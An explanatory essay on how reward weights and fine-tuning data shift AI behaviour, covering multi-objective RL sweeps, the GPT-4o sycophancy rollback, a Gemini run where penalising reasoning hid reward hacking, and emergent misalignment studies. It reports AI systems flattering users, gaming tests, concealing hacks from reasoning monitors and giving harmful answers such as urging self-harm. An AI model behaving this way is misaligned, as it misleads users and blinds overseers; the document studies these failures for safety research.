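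Influence limits still require choosing a trade-off. Moving one limit across its range took the agent from always going right to always going up, but through a series of mixtures of the two actions instead of a direct switch. Each run of a mixture still ends in a single action. Weighted training and influence limits also produced different results on a real robot arm, which had to put a peg in a hole without pressing too hard. At both weight settings the researchers tried, weighted training concentrated on one objective at first, whereas the agent with influence limits improved on both throughout.

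A year later, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) moved the trade-off to the last step. Each objective still produces its own probabilities, and the weights determine how much each set counts in fitting the combined policy. In a test where the compromises, like Middle, lay below the straight line between the extremes, weighted sums of rewards found only the extremes, while the new method found policies along the whole front.

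Newer work still bounds each objective separately. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines PPO, a common training method that clips, or cuts off, updates above a certain size. Late in training, the rate at which pairs of objectives pulled the policy in opposite directions was often between 30% and 55%. Adding up the objectives before clipping can make their signals cancel out. Clipping each objective first and applying the weights afterwards preserves signals that would otherwise be lost.

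### What weight sweeps show

In a weight sweep, researchers train or test an agent at a series of weights on its objectives. Nguyen ran a very coarse one with a car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The car loses a point for each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration. When the time penalty had zero weight, the agent learned to do nothing, which avoids both acceleration penalties.

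Nguyen tried time weights of only 0, 0.5 and 1, so the switch from doing nothing to escaping could occur anywhere between 0 and 0.5. An attempt ends after 100 steps. If escaping took 60 steps, 40 of them with acceleration, and the two acceleration penalties had equal weights, doing nothing would be optimal up to a time weight of one third. Lowering the time weight from 0.5 to 0.3 could then make an active agent completely idle.

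O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, ran a finer sweep. Their agent protects a simulated computer network from an intruder. Restoring an infected machine from a backup removes the intruder but also shuts down services that people are using. The researchers trained a policy at each of eleven weights, in steps of 0.1, and tested each policy 1,000 times. Their appendix lists eleven pairs of scores, which match their description of the sweep when read in order of weight:

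| Weight on user access | Defence score (nearer zero is better) | User access score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The results change little up to a weight of 0.2. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe a roughly linear trade-off from there to 0.6, where users gain a lot of access and security falls only slightly. Beyond 0.6, defence gets much worse and access improves only slightly. The last step brings the largest loss, almost half of the total fall in the defence score, and adds only 49 points of access.

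In that last step, the weight on defence falls from 0.1 to 0. Two policies with equal user access then tie, even if one of them lets the intruder take over the network. Any positive weight on defence, however small, would break the tie. Similarly, nothing in the idle car's reward favoured escaping once time had no weight. Reducing a weight to zero can therefore matter far more than the same reduction elsewhere in the range.

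The sweep can't show whether the results jump between tested values. User access rises by 1,156 points between 0.5 and 0.6, over a third of its range, and this could be one sudden switch or a steady climb. Chance in training also affects the results. The policy trained at 0.4 is worse on both objectives than the one trained at 0.3, which could not happen if both were optimal.

Even steps of 0.01 in the weights can be too coarse to find every policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained weighted agents at 101 settings in a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten policies on the front, and the agents found only eight. The researchers expected a better choice of weights to find the other two. Any policy that is best over a range wider than 0.01 must be best at one of the tested weights, so each missing policy must be best over a narrower range, unless it was missed because three agents failed to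 find the best policy for their weights. A sweep that skips such a policy makes two smaller jumps in behaviour look like one large one.

Training a separate agent for every setting of the weights requires a lot of computation, so many recent systems use a single network that takes the weights as an input. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in three games, each with three objectives and 30 settings of the weights. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher weight on an objective always brings a higher score on it and −1 if it always brings a lower one. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so giving it more weight generally made the agent worse at it. An optimal agent never does worse on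 an objective when its weight rises and the other weights keep their proportions, so this was a failure of training or reward design.

A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a sudden change in behaviour, because it mainly measures whether behaviour moves in the right direction. In a sweep of evenly spaced weights, the agent in the three-plan example changes its behaviour only once, yet the rank correlation between the weight on speed and its actual speed would be about 0.87.

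Two robotics papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how carefully engineers must choose weights. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares a weighted sum with a method that ranks the objectives in strict order. The weighted sum matched the ranking method's best results only near a weight of 1. At much larger weights, the robot still succeeded at its task but stopped following the requested route. The best weight also depended on the size of the steering steps. A weight of 1 was best for small steps, but its performance fell to 55.6% with steps four times as large, where a weight of 0.1 still worked well. The ranking method was less sensitive and its results varied less between repeats, but its average success rate was not significantly higher.

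By contrast, *MAPL* (2026) found that the weights for a walking robot needed little tuning. Large weights of quite different sizes on speed and stability led to similar results, while a large weight on smoothness led to poor ones. It was enough to give the more influential objectives larger weights. Both results fit the theory, because how precisely a developer must set the weights depends on how wide the flat regions between ties are in that task.

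### Similar scores, different behaviour

All these sweeps measure behaviour by its scores, so they can miss an abrupt change in what the system does. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasures on both sides of the submarine. Some neighbouring policies on the Pareto front have nearly the same treasure and time scores but send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were hostile territory, this difference would be critical, but neither score would reflect it.

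To find such pairs, the researchers trained an encoder, a network that turns recordings of behaviour into points in space, with similar behaviours close together. They measured how well closeness in score predicted closeness in behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result was about 0.5 for the left-right sea and about 1 for a sea with treasures along a smooth slope.

The researchers designed the left-right sea to produce such pairs, so it shows only that the pairs are possible. Their tests on two simulated robots give a better idea of how common they are. Among 80 policies for a running robot, behaviour changed smoothly along the front, with a score of 0.991. Among 160 policies for a hopping robot, the score was 0.945, and a few neighbours differed sharply. One policy lunged forward with large movements, while the next stayed upright and moved smoothly. The two came from separate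 training processes, so chance could have caused some of the difference. Mone and colleagues also ordered the policies by score instead of changing a weight gradually, so they did not measure how small a change in weight would turn one policy into the other.

### Objectives learned from people

In all of these experiments except *MAPL*, which learned from preferences, researchers wrote the reward for each objective by hand. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learned the objectives from teachers who compared pairs of short recordings. In one task, one teacher preferred a robot that ran fast and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. LEMUR learned a separate reward model for each teacher and trained six policies, each weighting the two teachers differently.

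The researchers compared this with a single agent trained on the average of the teachers' rewards, and with another trained on one reward model for all the feedback. Both made little progress. When two teachers want opposite things, averaging their rewards may cancel much of the difference between good and bad actions, leaving the agent's options nearly tied in almost every situation. However, the comparison favours LEMUR, because each teacher was scored on whichever of its six policies suited them best, while each single agent had only one policy.

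Training a set of policies in advance lets people inspect the alternatives before they switch. But there are still gaps between the policies, so a set of six can cover a wide range of trade-offs only in large steps.

Learned rewards raise a further question, which is whether a policy that is best for some weighting of them is also best for some weighting of what people really want. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, proved in July 2026 that, with two objectives, it is. Their proof assumes that the learned model reproduces a person's comparisons exactly, including how often the person calls two options incomparable. Comparisons reveal the sum of the two objectives but not the strength of the conflict between them. If the objectives are in the right order, the weights are related by

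true weight = 0.5 + *c* × (learned weight − 0.5),

where *c* is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Equal weights stay equal, so the tie between Fast and Careful would remain at 0.5. With Middle raised to (7, 7), the switches would move from 0.375 and 0.625 to 0.25 and 0.75 if *c* were 0.5. If *c* were 0.2, the learned weights would cover true weights only from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent would choose Middle at every setting. The guarantee therefore works in one direction only: every policy the agent finds is best for some true weighting, but it may miss others.

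With three objectives, the guarantee of Pareto optimality holds only for weights fairly close to equal. At the most extreme weights, another policy could be better on all three objectives, by up to a quarter of the widest objective's range. Neither result limits how much behaviour can change when policies tie, because both concern which policies are optimal, not how much those policies differ.

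## Reward changes in production: GPT-4o in 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026

Companies also change the rewards of models already in wide use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

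OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the same week, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

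### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. Its engineers often prepare an update by making many small changes to the training process, testing each one separately and then combining them into a single model, which they evaluate before launch. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to the use of feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to the freshness of the data.

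One of the changes added an extra reward in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

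OpenAI gave no figures, but an invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a model can answer frankly or flatteringly, and the combined reward favours the frank answer by 0.10. Engineers plan three changes, each of which happens to favour flattery by 0.04.

| Changes included | Frank answer's lead | Flattering answers at temperature 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.7% |
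| Any one | 0.06 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.02 | 27% |
| All three | −0.02 | 73% |

A model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would stay frank after any one or two of the changes but flatter every time after all three. Each change reduces the frank answer's lead in score, and the reductions add up, so no complicated interaction between the changes is needed. Engineers who looked only at the model's answers would see nothing wrong until the last change went in.

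A model that chooses its answers probabilistically would give some warning. In the table, a single change raises the share of flattering answers from 0.7% to about 5%. In 500 test conversations, that would mean about 24 flattering answers instead of 3, which testers would easily notice if they were counting them, but not otherwise.

A new signal can also weaken an old one directly, even if nobody intends it to. If the weights must add up to 1 and a new signal takes 10% of the total, a primary signal that had 60% drops to 54%. Training methods such as GRPO, which measure advantage in standard deviations, have a similar effect. If the primary reward has a standard deviation of 1 and an independent new signal has one of 0.75, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.25, so a given difference in the primary reward counts for only 80% as much as before. OpenAI didn't say which mechanism had weakened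 its primary signal.

OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy to rewards alone. It also found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal clearly changed the objective's weights, and how much each change contributed is unknown.

### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, so a model that agreed too readily with a well-meaning person could pass them. No release test tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process.

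OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing results from a small group of users who tried the new version with results from users who kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had used to train the model. If the model had learned to get better ratings through flattery, this would have looked like an improvement. Even when a test based on the new reward confirms that training worked, it can't show whether the reward was a good one.

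The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good scores, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' vague unease. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a similar failure in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents. Its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. Both companies added the specific test after the incident. A developer can write such a test in advance only for a behaviour it has thought of. OpenAI had thought of this one, as its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy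 in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

### Cliff or large push?

Some of OpenAI's remarks suggest a behavioural cliff. The company didn't announce the change in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update", and it wrote that the changes may have tipped the scales when combined. On this reading, the old model was almost as inclined to flatter as to be frank, and a modest shift in the rewards was enough to make it favour flattery.

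The shift may also have been large without anyone measuring it. The update added a new signal to the reward rather than just moving a weight from 0.49 to 0.51, and signals of this kind can favour agreement in a great many conversations. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If the shift was large, the model pleased people more because it was rewarded more for doing so, and the result was surprising because of poor measurement rather than a tie.

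The main evidence for a cliff is that each change looked good on its own, but only on tests that didn't measure sycophancy. Each change could have made the model considerably more flattering without anyone noticing, and the combined effect would then have been in proportion to its causes. To support the cliff interpretation, OpenAI would need to show that each change alone left sycophancy almost unchanged.

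The speed of the change in April is little evidence for or against a sudden flip. Users went straight from the old version to the new one, so they would have seen a jump even if the model's behaviour shifts gradually as its objective changes. Restoring the old version shows that OpenAI could undo the change, but not how close the old version had been to switching.

The large-push reading fits the published facts slightly better, because it doesn't require GPT-4o to have been near a tie. But the evidence is thin, since OpenAI published neither the weights nor the results of varying them. Knowing the new signal's weight would help a great deal. If all signals were on a scale from 0 to 1 and the new one took 5% of the total weight from the others, no answer's reward could change by more than 0.05. The safety test derived from Xu's theorem implies that an optimal policy would then have switched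 only where its margin was 0.10 or less. If the signal took 40%, which few people would call a small change, much wider margins would have been at risk.

OpenAI could settle much of this, and it may already have some of the models it needs, since it tests adjustments separately. Each of the three changes it named can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Scoring a model with each combination for sycophancy would show whether the effects add up steadily or appear only when changes are combined. Training more models with the thumbs signal at, say, 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to its actual weight would show how sharply sycophancy changes as the weight increases. Trait Selection Decomposition, the method from Apollo Research, could help identify which part of the training was responsible.

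### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

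These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a bad update before release, but the model's behaviour remains just as sensitive to its rewards. A sycophancy test would have caught the April 2025 update whether flattery had risen suddenly or gradually, so the test is useful even though the cause remains uncertain. But it detects only sycophancy, and the next combination of changes might affect a different behaviour.

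In its first statement, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which changes the objective itself. This may move the model away from the point where flattery scores highest, but it also creates a new balance between objectives, with its own points where competing behaviours tie. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, because the evidence arrives weeks or months after the answer. In the same statement, OpenAI promised users a choice of several default personalities, so that one setting would not have to suit everybody, though each personality would still have to pass its own tests.

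Later reports show that OpenAI has kept working on the problem, but they are weak evidence on whether its measures succeeded. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian trade press, reports that OpenAI is increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when there is good reason to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (November 2026) covers sycophancy in a review of what was new in the document. Improvements to the Model Spec are welcome, but it already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

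Users disagree about the results. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasts complaints that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever with a reporter's five tests, which "told a different story". Five tests are too few to settle the matter, because a model that flattered people in 30% of such conversations would still show no flattery in all five about one time in six.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

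OpenAI added a reward when training GPT-4o, and the model produced too much of the rewarded behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended, for example by fooling the tests that check the model's code.

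Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was "not part of any production model", according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

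If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Telltale words fell by more than half, so the model probably used fewer of them even about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen, when it had risen by about a quarter.

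Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had removed the "thought visibility" that let the penalty affect the reasoning, and there the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the cause much clearer than in the GPT-4o case, although one run of each kind leaves some room for chance. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway because hacks earned reward.

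A simple example shows why a penalty can make a model hack silently instead of making it honest. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.5, and a hack earns 0.9 whether or not the model mentions it. A penalty of 0.1 for mentioning a hack lowers the reward for open hacking to 0.8, so silent hacking becomes the best policy. A penalty of 0.001 would do the same for an optimal agent. But even a penalty of 10 would not make honesty the best policy, because silent hacking would still earn 0.9.

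To change that, the penalty has to apply to the hack itself. If a grader caught one hack in five from the solution alone, the expected penalty would be a fifth of the nominal one, so the nominal penalty would have to exceed 2 before honesty earned more reward. If the grader caught four in five, a nominal penalty above 0.5 would be enough.

An optimal agent would have switched completely to silent hacking, but in Google's run almost two thirds of the model's hacks were still open at the end. The odds of a hack being silent rather than open rose about 4.5-fold, and another increase of that size would have taken the silent share from 36% to 72%. With readings only from the start and end of the run, we can't tell whether the shift was steady or sudden. The model already hacked silently some of the time at the start, so training had that behaviour to reinforce.

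How easily a model can adjust its written reasoning may also matter. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Google's small run may have used a model with different abilities, so this is only a possible part of the explanation.

A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that learned to hack their training tasks. Some of the runs included a KL penalty, which grows as a policy's probabilities move away from the base distribution. With this penalty, a model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning was about actually solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty is smaller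 for ordinary problem-solving text, which stays close to what the model would have written before training, than for open plans to cheat. However, models trained without the penalty misbehaved more in other tests.

A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where developers can see that it intends to cheat, and penalising that reasoning removes the evidence faster than it reduces the cheating. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

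## Fine-tuning data: how much bad data changes a model's character

Developers also change a model's behaviour through the examples they use for fine-tuning. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful or wrong examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

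Most studies measure misalignment with a judge, a second language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues' model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security course.

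### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

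One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning then makes the bad answers in the new data more probable, which it can do by strengthening a persona that would give such answers. That persona also influences what the model writes about everything else.

Later experiments support much of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Adjusting features in misaligned models reduced the rate to about 1%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such structures form early in pretraining and still influence the finished model.

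Nadaf identified persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning, by having the model read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn such advice without becoming more broadly misaligned.

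Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They found that the closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no such pattern. A complete switch of character would not explain why misalignment spreads unevenly, but a persona that becomes more active on some questions than on others could still fit both sets of results.

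### The share of bad data as a weight

Fine-tuning minimises a cost averaged over all the examples. If a share *p* of them is bad, the average is

cost = *p* × cost on bad examples + (1 − *p*) × cost on good examples.

This is a weighted sum, so *p* acts as an objective weight during training. But it need not produce a cliff. The cost of an example is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's answer. Suppose the good and bad examples contain the same kinds of question, and the model gives the bad answer with probability *x*. The average cost is then

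−*p* ln *x* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*),

which is lowest at *x* = *p*. An ideal learner would give bad answers to 25% of these questions after training on 25% bad data, and to 26% after training on 26%. There is no tie at which it would switch.

The fine-tuning objective doesn't score answers to questions unrelated to the training data, so the model's behaviour on those questions depends on how the original model connects them with the questions in that data. This resembles trait hitchhiking, where training spreads an unrewarded trait because it occurs together with a rewarded one.

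The calculation also changes if the learner can tell from the questions which examples are bad. If all the bad answers are to coding questions and all the good ones are to ordinary questions, an ideal learner gives bad answers only to coding questions, whatever share of the examples is bad.

### OpenAI's mixtures

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data while keeping the total at 6,000 examples, a more systematic test than Xu's removal of about 200 prompts. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice. They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts. Their grader was stricter than Betley and colleagues' and counted only answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

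Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health-advice data (1,500 examples) was bad. With code it took 75% (4,500 examples), and the misalignment was still mild. In both series, the toxic-persona feature became much more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower limit, because earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

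These are not small changes in data, and the tested shares of bad data are too far apart to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The early rise in the persona feature suggests that at least part of the change had begun well before the test detected it.

The reverse change took much less data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours declined, but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

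Treating the share of bad data as a weight has a limit, because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of the examples, while training responds strongly to recent ones. In the mixture with 75% insecure code, 1,500 good examples did not prevent mild misalignment, but about 120 were enough when they came last.

### Why thresholds differ

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, place the dangerous range lower, at 10% to 25% bad data. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, covering code, finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% bad answers. But their account of this range is inconsistent. In the abstract, they write that this much bad data damages performance on the subject but not moral alignment. In the results, they call both effects insignificant, and in the discussion, they report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers.

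Their graphs show noticeable effects on moral alignment only beyond 75% bad data in finance, health and law, and none for code. The original GPT-4o gave only one dangerous answer to 400 questions, so a tenfold rise would mean about ten. The 10% to 25% range is better read as a warning about answer quality on the trained subject than as the point where a model's character changes.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical answers into general training data and found effects at even smaller shares of bad data. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's score for honesty under pressure fell by 25%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 8%. They report that, on a separate test of deception, clear misalignment appeared in Qwen at 2% bad data and in Llama at about 30%.

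Llama's results don't support a threshold, though. Its deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, which looks more like noise. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with no bad data to 22.8% with 2% and 26.3% with 20%, which is closer to a gradual increase.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty in four models at extremely low shares of bad medical data, and honesty improved only modestly as the share fell. Much of the effect on honesty may therefore come from the first few bad examples. Dishonesty tests can detect such changes long before a model starts recommending crimes.

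The wording of the test questions can matter even more. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, much like the coding examples. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when 20% of the training data was insecure code, and 25.0% when 90% was.

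An ideal learner would behave similarly, because the format of a question indicates whether it belongs with the bad examples. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, good and bad answers belonged to the same domain, so the model had no such clue. The slope also differs with the new prompt. The first 20% of insecure code accounts for most of the effect, and raising the share from 20% to 90% adds less than three percentage points.

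Misalignment changed more sharply on some individual questions than that average suggests. On some, it began abruptly beyond a certain share of bad data, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the differences between peaks and troughs were too large to be chance. Of the results in the mixture experiments, those on these questions come closest to a sudden change in behaviour.

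The domain and format of the training data also change the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that their code models scored lower on misalignment partly because they often answered with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the underlying content. Across their tests, changing only the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

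Domingues and colleagues compared eight models by fine-tuning them on thirteen datasets with the same procedure. They measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may partly reflect the training method, which adjusted only some components of that model's unusual architecture. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the usual eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on their scale, so a model can be below the threshold on one test and above it on another.

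### How a pass mark can create a jump

A grader can create an apparent threshold when it converts scores into verdicts. Suppose a model's average alignment score falls by exactly 10 points for every additional 20% of bad data. Individual answers vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers that fail then depends on the pass mark:

| Bad data | Average score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 40 |
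|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 70 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 60 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 50 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 40 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 30 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

With a pass mark of 30 and 800 answers at each share of bad data, researchers would expect about one misaligned answer at 40%, 18 at 60% and 127 at 80%. They might conclude that misalignment emerges somewhere above 40%, even though the average score fell by the same amount at every step. With a pass mark of 40, the apparent threshold would be 20 percentage points lower for the same answers.

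*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass/fail measure can jump while the underlying score changes only in small steps. A related effect occurs when an answer passes only if all its parts are correct. If each of ten independent parts is correct 80% of the time, the whole answer is correct 11% of the time. If each part is instead correct 90% of the time, the figure for the whole answer more than triples, to 35%.

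Real judges also use only a few of the scores on their scales. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often it gave one particular score. If 4% of answers scored 20 or less and another 9% scored exactly 30, for example, the rate would be 13% with the 30s counted as misaligned and 4% without them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in different ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned.

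Changing the cut-off score does not usually change the direction of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies five cut-offs between 20 and 40 to one set of scores. At each cut-off, nearly every run showed less misalignment after the training under study, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points across the cut-offs.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the persona feature was rising while their pass/fail score stayed at zero. However, a feature's activity is not the same as how harmful an answer is. Plotting the average score at each share of bad data would test the explanation more directly.

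Researchers have had the same debate about sudden gains in language models' abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes later work in which a tipping point remained even under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some discontinuities appear as two distinct groups of results among runs with different random seeds. Averaging such runs would make a real jump look gradual, the opposite of what a pass mark does.

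There is some evidence that emergent misalignment can increase abruptly even when it is measured without a pass mark. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared average scores for models trained on secure and insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then grew sharply. They also identified the same models as misaligned whether they defined misalignment by average score or by the proportion of bad answers. The pass mark can therefore explain some apparent thresholds but probably not all.

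### How common and how lasting the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it much less consistently in open models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only one seed, so chance elements of training were enough to determine whether the effect appeared in those three.

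In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Misalignment appeared late relative to progress on the task, which can be quick. DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered the task after 8 of the 40 training steps. Early stopping ends training before the change but does not make the change more gradual. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions could not be inspected, training at 3% of the default learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

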